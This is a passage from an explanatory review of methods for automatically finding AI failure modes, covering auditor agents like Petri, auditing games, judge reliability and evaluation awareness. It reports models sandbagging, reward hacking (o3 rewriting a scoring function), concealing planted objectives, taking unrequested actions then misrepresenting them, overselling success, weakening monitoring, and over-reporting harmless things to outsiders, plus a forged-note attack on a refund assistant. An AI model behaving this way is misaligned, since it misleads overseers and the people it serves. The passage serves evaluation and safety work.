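These figures measure how often the prompts the search finally selected caused a failure, not how often the model fails in everyday use. A figure of 100 means that every selected prompt drew an unjustified refusal. A low figure could mean either that the model is robust or that the search was bad at finding its weaknesses, as Murray and colleagues note about mathematics.

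Some of the failures are very odd. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request as probably illegal, apparently because the request mentioned invoices and vouchers, a failure that would matter to the owner of an online shop.

To find out whether these were flukes, the researchers reworded the 45 best prompts from each search in 20 ways and collected 100 answers to each version. In most searches, the average failure rate was in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than with the original wording. The researchers could also look for causes of Tülu 3's failures, because its developers have published its training data. The word "elucidate" appears in that data about 2,000 times, 85 percent of them in a single coding dataset, and the model tends to answer elaborately worded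 questions with code.

SURF needs less preparation than a grid because nobody has to choose a few axes by hand. But its triggers are only combinations of attributes from one dataset, and it tests single replies, whereas an auditor agent can hold a long conversation.

### Grouping wrong answers into failure modes

A list of 500 failures is of little use if nobody can see what they have in common. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that aims to find many failure modes, with enough examples of each. The value of the search is the number of cases in each mode, capped at a fixed maximum m, added up over all the modes found. With m set at 10, a hundred wrong answers of one kind score 10, while ten wrong answers of each of ten kinds score 100.

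The researchers could not maximise this sum directly, so they used it to guide the design of a tree search. The search starts with questions from an existing benchmark and can continue in two ways. A broad step asks for a question on a topic unlike those covered so far, and a local step makes a small change to a question that looks promising. To decide where to go next, the program gives each branch the value

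failure rate + β × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the point where the branches divide, n is the number of visits to this branch, and β sets how much the search favours neglected branches. Suppose N is 100 and β is 0.5. A branch with 80 visits and a failure rate of 60 percent gets 0.72, while one with 10 visits and a failure rate of 40 percent gets 0.74. The program tries the neglected branch next, although it has failed less often.

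ProbeLLM uses only questions with a checkable answer, and the model that writes them can run code and search the web to find that answer. A second program then groups the failures by the question and the kind of mistake. A language model describes each group after seeing some typical failures, along with borderline ones paired with similar questions that the target got right. The pairs help it describe the limits of the weakness.

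Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, starting from five benchmarks. The models got between 31 and 90 percent of the questions ProbeLLM generated wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 240 failures on the original benchmark questions fell into 4 groups, while a similar number on ProbeLLM's questions fell into 19. A test case cost less than 10 cents on average.

The larger number of groups is good evidence that the search was broader, but weaker evidence that there are 19 separate faults. The broad steps are designed to change the topic, and failures with the same cause may end up in different groups if their topics differ. The grouping program also left 37 percent of this model's failures ungrouped. Two earlier search methods did worse on the same model, with 61 and 77 percent ungrouped.

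This approach would suit the amounts that the refund assistant pays, but not rude replies or careless disclosures, which the order book cannot settle.

### A trained questioner for models that read images

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, trained a model to ask questions about photographs that another model would answer wrongly. A third model checked that each question was clear and answerable from the picture, and whether the answer was right. The reward for a question was

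a × variety × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

where V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a and b are fixed weights. Variety depends on how much the question's meaning differs from that of earlier successful questions about the same picture, and on how rarely earlier questions began with the same words. Because the formula multiplies variety by failure, a novel question that the target answers correctly earns nothing. This avoids the problem of the friendly e-mail about the weather.

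The researchers used 1,000 photographs and, in the main experiment, a target model with about 3 billion parameters. The target gave wrong answers to 47.6 percent of the trained questioner's valid questions, compared with 39.9 percent for the best method that did not use reinforcement learning. The trained questioner's questions covered 126 skills, such as reading signs or comparing parts of an object, while the best of the other methods covered 109. These figures count the skills tested by more than 20 questions, not the target's failures.

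Eleven skills, including detecting damage and working out how connectors join, came up only in searches that used reinforcement learning, and the target failed about half of the questions on them. Six other skills, such as recognising clouds, came up only in the other searches, and the target failed about 28 percent of those questions. The new method therefore found harder questions on the whole, but the older methods were still worth keeping because they found skills it missed.

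The researchers also removed the two variety terms to see what each contributed.

| Variety terms in the reward | Valid questions answered wrongly | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 108 |
| Meaning | 56.5% | 118 |
| Meaning and opening words | 47.6% | 126 |

The version without any variety terms looks best by a wide margin if failure rate is the only measure. It reached that rate by repeating a few types of question, much as Gopher had repeatedly produced questions about invisibility, so anyone comparing search tools by their success rates could easily choose the one that explores least.

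In another version, Jain and colleagues first trained the questioner on existing collections of known failures and then applied the same reward. The failure rate rose to 50.7 percent and the questions differed more from one another in meaning, but they covered only 109 skills. Starting from known failures seems to have made the search more effective in familiar areas while narrowing the range of skills it covered.

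## Automated search for failures nobody has named

A tester searching for a behaviour nobody has listed cannot start from a description of it. Researchers have instead started from an open request for new tasks, a loosely described situation, an earlier version of the same model, or a large collection of text. In each case, a person still defines part of what counts as a failure, which limits what the search can find.

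### A model that invents tasks for another model

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one language model test another as a curious user might. The first model, the "scientist", wrote small tests, and the second, the "subject", took them. In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both the scientist and the subject.

1. The program starts an archive with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting.
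2. The scientist receives some of the earlier tasks and writes a new *task family*, which consists of two related tasks, their instructions and a short program that scores the answers. If a task has no single right answer, the program passes the answer to a judge model.
3. The scientist tries the tasks on the subject, then corrects its own mistakes and adjusts the difficulty.
4. A model compares the new family with the five most similar ones in the archive, and the program discards it unless it is "interestingly new".
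5. The subject attempts each remaining task five times, and the program records whether it usually succeeds or fails.

After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 new families in 25 groups, ranging from recipes to legal drafting. The experiment cost $450, or about 34 cents per new family. Some of GPT-4o's failures were surprisingly basic, including two on skills that nobody had asked the scientist to test. When told to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. When told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog".

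About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end of the search, so it had not exhausted the possibilities. Similarly, Jain and colleagues' trained questioner reached some skills only late in training, after it had exploited the target's basic weaknesses.

When Lu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist instead, it produced 2,873 new families for the same subject model, many of them on abstract topics such as quantum-inspired biology. A tester who relies on one scientist will therefore mostly find failures in the areas that model tends to write about.

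Human reviewers considered 92 percent of the GPT-4o tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with theirs but were slightly too generous, and agreement was worse on very difficult tasks. Lu and colleagues highlight one task, counted as a success, that describes an object that looks from the side like a rectangle with a triangle on top. GPT-4o answered that it was a pyramid, which is wrong because a pyramid looks like a triangle from the side. Generous scoring is a serious weakness in a search for unknown failures, because nobody is likely to recheck an answer that has passed.

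Deciding which results were surprising was harder to automate than writing the tasks. Lu and colleagues first asked online participants, who marked about 37 percent of the tasks as surprising, far too many to be useful. They then asked the model to predict what would surprise people, but it flagged trivial successes and missed failures that the researchers found striking, so the researchers picked the examples by hand.

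The method also treats a failure as an unsolved task, so a harmful answer passes if it solves the task.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) applies automatic discovery to agents that use tools. It reports 1,244 explained failures from 347 generated environments, which a model turned into 536 descriptions of failure modes. In one failure mode, an agent treats handing a case to a person as completing it. But the average is only about 2.3 failures per description, so many descriptions probably rest on one or two cases and may not describe a recurring problem.

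### Auditor agents and the seeds they start from

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses auditor agents to test a target model. A researcher writes a seed instruction, and the auditor turns it into a conversation with the target. The auditor plays the user, writes the target's system prompt, and invents tools and their results. If an approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. A judge model then scores each conversation on several dimensions, such as deception, and people read the ones with the most worrying scores.

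A seed for the refund assistant could be as short as "test how the assistant treats a customer who seems confused". The auditor might play someone who has ordered the same kettle four times and cannot remember why. If the assistant politely rejects three of the returns as late and never suggests speaking to an employee, the judge may flag the conversation. The person who wrote the seed would have specified a confused customer, but not the repeated orders or the assistant's response.

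Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed scenarios covering behaviours such as flattery, encouraging delusions, seeking power and resisting shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but the comparison was less certain because Claude tended to speculate about being tested. Anthropic considered the set of scenarios too small to explore many unusual behaviours.

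In some conversations, models working for fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic had already described this behaviour when it released Claude 4, so Petri did not discover it. But when Anthropic varied the scenarios, it found that models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless things, such as a company putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the sea. These triggers were odd enough that few people would have written them down in advance.

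Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181. Some of the new seeds involved agents that collude with one another, and others involved private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. Two auditor models each ran every seed once against each target, producing 362 conversations per target. Three judges then scored each conversation, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per target.

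People still brainstorm the seeds. Anthropic's researchers spend most of their seed-writing time listing possible behaviours and situations, drawing on real incidents, published research and conversations with colleagues. This is much like filling in a hazard table, except that the researchers can leave the details to the auditor.

The mix of seeds also affects the scores. Suppose a model lies in half of the conversations that start from tempting seeds and never lies in the rest. If 10 of 181 seeds are tempting and each seed is used once, the model lies in about 5 conversations, or 3 percent. Adding 40 equally tempting seeds raises the figure to about 25 out of 221, or 11 percent, though the model has not changed. Anthropic acknowledges that the number of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour is "largely arbitrary". The scores are useful for comparing models on the same seeds, but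 they do not show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

Reading the conversations can reveal more than the scores do. Petri scores deception and unrequested action separately, and Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users. When Anthropic's researchers read the conversations to find out why, they saw that the model often took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned.

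Petri's third version lets users change the auditor and the target separately. It also adds a tool for making tests more realistic and a link to Bloom, which is used to study one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic has handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep Petri independent of any AI company. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool now comes with more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring dimensions, and users can write their own. The shop would have to write its own, because a library written to test for sabotage and deception is unlikely to cover confused customers.

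### Comparing a model before and after a change

A developer who updates a model can compare the new version with the old one. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) introduces a program that describes the differences in words.

1. The program groups a large set of prompts by subject and has both versions answer all of them.
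2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a description of how the versions differ.
3. A second model receives the description and new answers from the same group, without being told which version wrote them. It scores how well each answer fits the description of one version or the other.
4. The program keeps the description only if the scores separate the two versions better than chance would explain. Because it tests many descriptions, it uses a statistical correction that aims to keep false findings to about 5 percent of those it accepts.
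5. Another model summarises the themes that recur in the accepted descriptions.

Pope and colleagues score a description by the probability that it ranks a random answer from one version and a random answer from the other in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect description would score 1.

Pope and colleagues first tested the program on differences they had created. They gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt a personality trait, using 36 different traits and repeating each test four times. In every run, at least one accepted description identified the trait, even though the program used only prompts about other traits. On average, 65 percent of the subject groups led to a description that identified the trait. This was a fairly easy test, because they had chosen traits that show up clearly in ordinary text.

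They then examined three real changes to models. The table gives the average number of accepted descriptions over three runs.

| Change to the model | Prompts about personality and values (135 groups) | Prompts that invite stereotypes (50 groups) | Questions that invite common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's written reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
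| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited facts had the strangest side effects. After an edit to a fact about Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, and turned biographies of entertainers into biographies of politicians. It also justified harm and deception more readily. A standard personality test, which measures only whether a model would begin its answer with "yes" or "no", showed almost no change.

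Removing Harry Potter from the model made it more likely to leave blanks or give people the wrong job when it completed sentences. The effect was weak, with an average score of 0.59, and barely appeared outside one of the three sets of prompts. A developer who had used only the personality prompts would have found no side effects.

Nobody had to name these behaviours in advance, but people still chose the two versions and the prompts, and had to decide which differences were bad. For example, the model trained on written reasoning also became more consistent in rejecting harm, which most developers would welcome. The comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share, and Pope and colleagues warn that it may miss rare failures and those that appear only under attack.

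This method seems well suited to failures like the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, because the flattery was common in ordinary conversations and OpenAI had the previous version for comparison. A description such as "the new version praises weak ideas" might have added weight to the testers' feeling that something was off. The shop could run 2,000 old e-mails through its assistant before and after every update. Pope and colleagues spent about nine cents on each description they generated and tested, so even a small business could afford the method.

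### Mining text for errors and naming the pattern

An earlier method also identified the behaviour from the data. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) studied CLIP, a model that converts text into lists of numbers. Many image generators used these lists to determine what to draw. If CLIP converts two sentences with different meanings into almost the same list, it must have misrepresented at least one of them.

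Their system, MultiMon, used this rule to look for errors without any correct answers to compare against.

1. It compared every pair of sentences in a collection. It kept the 150 pairs that CLIP treated as most similar among those that a second language model treated as different.
2. GPT-4 read these pairs and described the general kinds of mistake they had in common.
3. GPT-4 wrote 82 new pairs for each description, and the system counted how many of them CLIP also confused.

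GPT-4 described 14 kinds of mistake based on two collections. For instance, CLIP often ignored the word "not" and barely distinguished "a few books" from "many books". For 12 of the 14 kinds, at least half of the new pairs also confused CLIP. Tong and colleagues also tested 100 pairs on image generators, and 80 led to at least one wrong picture. When they gave GPT-4 random pairs to study instead, the number was about 20.

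Without the mined pairs, language models named only 2 of the 14 kinds of mistake, and their descriptions were much less useful for producing new errors. This is good evidence that the method does more than repeat what a language model already associates with image generators. But other researchers had already documented some of the 14, including the trouble with "not".

The results also depended on the collection of sentences, since confusion about time appeared in only one of the two and confusion about numbers only in the other. The rule detects only sentences that CLIP wrongly treats as alike, so it would miss a sentence that CLIP misrepresented without confusing it with another in the collection.

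The shop could apply a similar rule to its assistant by looking for messages with very different meanings that get almost the same reply. "The charger is the wrong colour" and "the charger burned my hand" might both get an apology and a correct refund. Seeing them side by side could alert an employee to the fire hazard, even if nobody had thought to check for dangerous products. The search would also return hundreds of pairs where identical replies are reasonable, and somebody would have to recognise the important one.

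### Searching for a flaw that somebody has planted

These examples show that automated searches can find unnamed behaviours, but not how many they miss. To measure that, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask somebody else to find it, an exercise called an *auditing game*.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to earn high scores in training, even by means its developers did not intend, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another exercise, also in 2025, investigators who could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately performing below their ability.

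People cannot play the same game twice because they know the answer afterwards, so researchers at Anthropic gave the 2025 game to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that tools for inspecting the model's internal calculations and tools for searching its training data by meaning were key to winning.

One hidden objective is too few to show how well agents do in general. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit it, which gave 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one 16 times. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

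| What the agent could use | Investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation and a tool that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and a tool that makes the model begin its replies with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Conversation and a tool that makes the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
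| Conversation and a tool that makes the model continue text outside a chat | 58.0% |

In the three most successful versions, a second model wrote many varied inputs for the agent. Without that help, the same techniques were no better than conversation alone, partly because the agent rarely used them well.

The agent found one especially well-hidden behaviour by making the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everybody else normally. When it had to invent users, it produced people who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated staff from different companies. In one set of investigations, the agent identified the behaviour this way 15 times out of 16, but rarely did so through conversation alone.

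Petri's results depend heavily on its seeds. With Petri, the agent recognised a model that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 by conversation alone. But it recognised a model that withheld information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. Sheshadri and colleagues partly blame the seeds, which concentrated on a fairly narrow range of situations, many of them chances to commit sabotage. The agent also relied too heavily on Petri's summaries and questioned the model about a third as often as it otherwise would. Petri's conversations may therefore have contained useful evidence despite the lower overall score.

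Tools for inspecting a model's internal calculations had mixed results. On one group of models, one such tool raised the agent's success in finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved the overall rate by more than about two percentage points. The tools that worked in the 2025 game may therefore have suited that particular model.

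A more capable agent would probably do better than Haiku 4.5, but the game was easier than a real search. The agent knew that somebody had planted a flaw, while an investigator of a real model doesn't know how many flaws there are, or whether there are any. The agent also had ten guesses, and narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually.

### Many failing cases but no new failure mode

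A search may find many new failures without finding a new failure mode. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, looked for rewordings that made the model Qwen3-32B get a multiple-choice question wrong. They had already studied six kinds of rewording, such as adding a misleading detail. In October 2026, they reported a search that was not limited to those six.

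The search started with 241 questions that the model answered correctly. A language model wrote natural rewordings, and an automatic check removed any that changed the meaning or gave away the answer. A formula then predicted how likely each rewording was to cause a mistake, based on how strongly the model had favoured the right answer to the original question, how far the rewording shifted the model's internal state, and how much that shift grew over the next two layers of calculation. For each question, the program kept the four riskiest rewordings, produced variations on them and repeated this three times. The search scored 25,691 rewordings without using the model's answers to any of them.

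When Hu and colleagues checked the answers at the end, 193 of the 964 rewordings selected in the last round had caused a mistake (20 percent), compared with 12 of the 482 that the formula had rated as low-risk (2.5 percent). The eightfold difference shows that the formula could identify fragile cases, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit of the search because it sets the riskiest rewordings against some of the safest. Among the high-risk rewordings selected at the start, 12.6 percent had caused mistakes, so three rounds of searching raised the rate by a little over half.

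Before seeing the answers, Hu and colleagues had also grouped the rewordings by kind of change, hoping to find a new kind that worked across many questions. None of the 12 groups gave a clear rule. Some were tied to a particular subject, and others mixed synonyms with several unrelated changes.

There may have been no pattern to find. In a separate experiment with other questions, Hu and colleagues put the answer options in four different orders. Of 32 rewordings that caused a mistake in at least one order, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four. A mistake that disappears when the options are reordered looks more like a chance weakness than a recurring fault. But the researchers also acknowledge that their generator may have written too narrow a range of rewordings, or that their grouping method may have missed a real pattern.

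If 200 e-mails that cause failures all contain a forged approval note, the shop can stop them with one rule. If they have nothing in common, the shop can correct those 200 cases and still know very little about the next one, so it would do better to limit the damage, for instance by capping the total the assistant can refund in a day.

### The judge's rubric limits which harms a search can find

The claim that automation finds unknown failures is well supported for triggers and, to a lesser extent, for behaviours. Nobody had listed, as a possible failure, a model that reports a sweet factory for using sugar or one that presents singers as Albanian politicians. But the harms in these experiments were familiar, such as leaked information, false statements and support for deception.

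An automated search reports only the conversations that its judge scores highly. The judge follows a *rubric*, a set of written scoring instructions. If something new and terrible happens in a conversation but the judge gives it a low score under the rubric, the conversation stays in a log file with thousands of others. Automation therefore shifts much of the work of imagining failures from writing test situations to writing the rubric. The earlier search tools have the same limit. Huang and colleagues look only for wrong answers to checkable questions, and SURF requires a description of the unwanted behaviour.

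The table shows how the four methods apply to two of the refund assistant's failures: the disclosed address and the thirty separate complaints about the overheating charger.

| Method | What people must supply | Disclosed address | Overheating charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tasks | What counts as solving a task | Missed unless the scoring forbids it | Missed, because every refund is correct |
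| Auditor agent | Seeds and a rubric | Likely to be found if the rubric is broad | Likely to be missed, because the judge reads one conversation at a time |
| Comparing versions | Two versions and a set of prompts | Found only if one version does it more often | Found only if the update changes how the assistant replies to such complaints |
| Mining for errors | A rule for spotting errors and a collection of messages | Likely to be missed, because the rule only compares replies | May be found, if somebody sees why the replies should differ |

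One answer to this problem is a broader rubric, such as asking whether the shop's owner would object to anything in the reply. Petri already has a dimension for anything "concretely concerning or dangerous". A capable judge model can flag the disclosure of an address as wrong without a specific rule about addresses.

Broad questions are less reliable for finding a new kind of failure. The judge then relies on its own idea of what is concerning, which comes from its training and may have the same gaps as the target's. It may also misclassify a new behaviour as a familiar one. In one of the auditing games, Petri's summaries correctly described a model that became increasingly excited as a conversation went on, but the agent that read them concluded that the model was sycophantic and never identified the planted behaviour.

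A judge with a broad rubric would still miss the charger if it read one conversation at a time, because no single conversation contains the pattern. It would need to read a whole month of conversations and be asked what they have in common. When a harm spreads across many companies, no single company has all the relevant conversations.

The shop can check its rubric with little effort. Each month, an employee could read 50 randomly chosen conversations that the judge scored as harmless and note anything objectionable. Anything the employee finds is a failure that the automated search produced but could not detect, and the shop can add it to the rubric before the next run.

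## Checking that a discovered failure is real

Suppose an overnight search finds a conversation where the refund assistant paid £80 because of a note forged in the manager's name. Before the shop pays for a repair, staff need to know whether the assistant really broke a rule and whether it would do so again. They can run six checks: rerun the case, have somebody else score it, try it on a baseline model, change the wording, group it with similar cases and rate its severity. The quick checks come first because they remove many false alarms before anyone starts the slower ones.

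### Rerunning and rescoring

The Ethereum Foundation's *Triage is the product* (2026) describes using AI agents to find software bugs. At the first check, a suspected bug becomes a finding only if a self-contained program reproduces the failure on the real code, however confident the agent is. The program must also run for someone who did not write it.

One rerun is not enough to rule out a failure. If an e-mail has elicitation probability p, n reruns all miss the failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs 2 percent of the time, 50 reruns all miss it 36 percent of the time (0.98⁵⁰), and 200 reruns less than 2 percent. Fifty clean reruns therefore don't prove that the original finding was a mistake, and the payment record still shows that the failure happened once.

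Staff should also check that the test itself worked. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and tool faults as well as genuine failure modes. If the shop's imitation order system gave the assistant the wrong delivery date, a refund that looks forbidden may have been correct given that date.

The second scorer should see the conversation and the payment records, but not the first verdict. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR's investigators used AI models to help analyse the Hugging Face incident. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. A scorer with this habit might accept the assistant's statement that the manager had approved the refund.

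In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, a research organisation, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. When the judge model rated a case as severe, a second model wrote the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric. The judge also had to mark a verdict as a "tough call" if repeated judgements would split about evenly.

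A judge needs testing for both false alarms and missed cases. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector for *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by unintended means, such as reporting the right answer without doing the work. For two of the models, the researchers checked all 63 of the detector's flags by hand and confirmed every one. To test for missed cases, which this check could not reveal, they inserted correct answers into runs the detector had not flagged. It then flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing accounted for the answer, and wrongly flagged 2 of 45 in which the agent's code had produced it.

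### Comparing models and changing the wording

Running the same e-mail through a baseline model, such as the previous version of the assistant, helps staff find the cause. If only the new version gives the refund, the update probably caused the failure. If every model gives it, the weakness may be widespread, or a refund may be reasonable in the situation the e-mail describes.

Harmless models can also serve as controls on the auditor. In one exercise at Anthropic, a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that were overtly committing sabotage and did not flag two benign ones. Including the benign models made it possible to check that the audit did not simply flag every model, but five models are too few to give a reliable error rate.

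In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor model for concerning results or for identifying a planted behaviour. The model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing pairs of investigations was more robust, but they still had to include harmless targets in the training to keep false alarms rare.

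To find the trigger, staff change one feature of the e-mail at a time. The table uses invented results for the forged note.

| Version of the test | Wrong payments in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Original e-mail | 31 |
| Different customer, product and price | 29 |
| Same note in different words | 27 |
| Claim that the manager agreed by telephone | 6 |
| No mention of the manager | 0 |
| Original e-mail, previous version of the assistant | 4 |

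The presence of a written note matters much more than its exact wording, and the update seems to have made the assistant easier to fool. If changing the price had reduced the payments to zero, staff would have found a single fragile case rather than a failure mode.

A model's instructions can matter as much as the user's wording. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often agents took shortcuts that researchers had planted in machine-learning tasks. A "validity-aware" prompt reduced GPT-5.4's reward hacking by 24.4 percentage points, while changing the software around the agent made no clear difference. The auditor's materials can also affect the result. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), giving the auditor a codebase convincingly lowered reward-hacking scores in three of four pairings of auditor and target. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the prompt,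 tools and auditor.

### Grouping cases and rating severity

Forty confirmed cases may represent only three failure modes. Two cases belong to the same mode if the same kind of trigger produces the same kind of behaviour, and a practical test is whether one repair stops both. Automated grouping can help with large collections. Rosu and Wang sorted 81,000 transcripts into 14 types by the auditor's strategy. A model summarised each transcript in a paragraph, and a program grouped summaries with similar meanings. The shop could group failures in the same way, but an employee should read several cases from each group, because cases with similar subjects can have different causes.

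The grouping should include some conversations that the judge passed, because a judge that reads one record at a time misses failures like the overheating charger. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes this weakness.

Under the rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a case is severe if the behaviour either had serious consequences or was flagrant. In one example, a faulty tool returned sixteen empty answers to an agent's questions. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them as decisions for other agents to follow. The user noticed and little harm resulted, but the case still counts as severe because the agent had no basis for any of the answers. Another agent reported that it had verified a link on a page it could not see. Its claim was a reasonable guess that the user could check at a glance, so the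 case was not severe.

In the public dataset that Zhang used, 1.9 percent of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the monitoring or review of its work, and 1.8 percent contained a severe case of overselling success. These figures describe real use, but they can't be used to rank the models, because each model worked on a different set of sessions.

The shop should rate a forged note that costs it £80 as serious if dishonest customers can repeat the fraud, and the disclosure of a home address as serious even if it happens only once. If a flag suggests severe harm, staff should pause the assistant while they check.

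### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a search produces 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain real failures. The judge catches 98 percent of the real failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other transcripts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Everything else | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,093 | 94,907 | 100,000 |

Only 98 of the 5,093 flags are real, or about 2 percent. The judge's error rate is small, but there are 999 harmless transcripts for every failure, so it still produces a large number of false alarms. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking all of them takes about 424 hours.

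A second judge with the same error rates would leave about 346 flags, of which 96 (28 percent) would be real, if the two judges' mistakes were unrelated. Two copies of the same model would probably misread many of the same transcripts, so the second copy would remove far fewer false alarms.

Hall and Thompson tested how well current models do this work, using transcripts from METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent runs, of which people had reviewed 2,690. The auditors included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the records. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In one case, OpenAI's o3 had rewritten the scoring function so that it always passed, and every auditor recognised this. Catching more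 of the real problems meant sorting through more false alarms.

The catch rate for sandbagging may be too optimistic. METR produced nearly all its examples by instructing a model to underperform, then editing those instructions out of its written reasoning. METR warns that many examples are obvious and that some sandbagging may leave no sign in a transcript. A curated collection also makes false alarms look manageable. The reviewed part of METR's collection contains 1,014 benign runs, so a 5 percent error rate produces only about 50 false alarms.

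Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet suitable where nearly every case matters, but are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is. The estimate needs a correction for the judge's errors:

real share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (5.093% − 5%) / (98% − 5%), or 0.1 percent, the correct figure. But if staff thought the false-alarm rate was 4.9 percent, they would get 0.2 percent, twice the true figure. The same mistake would hardly matter for a behaviour that occurs in 10 percent of transcripts, because the estimate would be 10.1 percent. Hall and Thompson's conclusion is therefore sound for common misbehaviour but much less sound for rare failures.

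### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort results in either direction. The refund assistant might reject a forged note that it would accept from a real customer, or pay out because it assumes the money is imaginary. Checking flags cannot help in the first case, where the target behaves well only because it has noticed the test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on how well they ranked test transcripts above real ones, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

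Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model may not think about testing unless somebody asks. They also assume that the models answer honestly. What a model says about testing without being asked gives a lower limit. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it examined hardly ever mentioned being tested. Yet all six models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) had internal states that differed between test prompts and real ones. A model's silence is therefore poor evidence that it has not noticed the test, although an internal difference does not prove that it acts on what it notices.

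#### Petri 2.0's attempt at realism

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tested two ways of making audits more realistic. The first was to rewrite the seed instructions by adding concrete background and specific names, removing language that implied a lack of oversight, and moving opportunities for bad behaviour to later, less obvious places. The second was a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages before the target receives it and requests a rewrite if the message seems implausible.

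Anthropic ran the audits on ten target models with two auditors, and three judge models scored every transcript. The table shows the median drop in how often Claude models said they were being tested.

| Change | Relative drop in stated awareness |
|---|---|
| Rewritten seeds alone | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier alone | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These are relative drops. If a model had mentioned testing in 40 percent of conversations, a drop of 47.3 percent would bring that down to about 21 percent. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to fall too, but has no concrete evidence of how much.

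Some clues that a scenario is a test cannot be removed. A scenario about misusing sensitive information has to give the target sensitive information, even if that looks suspicious. The classifier therefore has to remove careless clues, such as inconsistent replies from a tool, without removing the temptation that the test depends on.

The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Researchers who read the transcripts concluded that this was probably because some models had missed or ignored the planted opportunity, which now came later and among more mundane material, rather than because their behavior had improved. A tester should therefore check whether the target opened the relevant file or message, and leave out of the pass rate any conversation in which it did not.

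### Artificial failures and false passes

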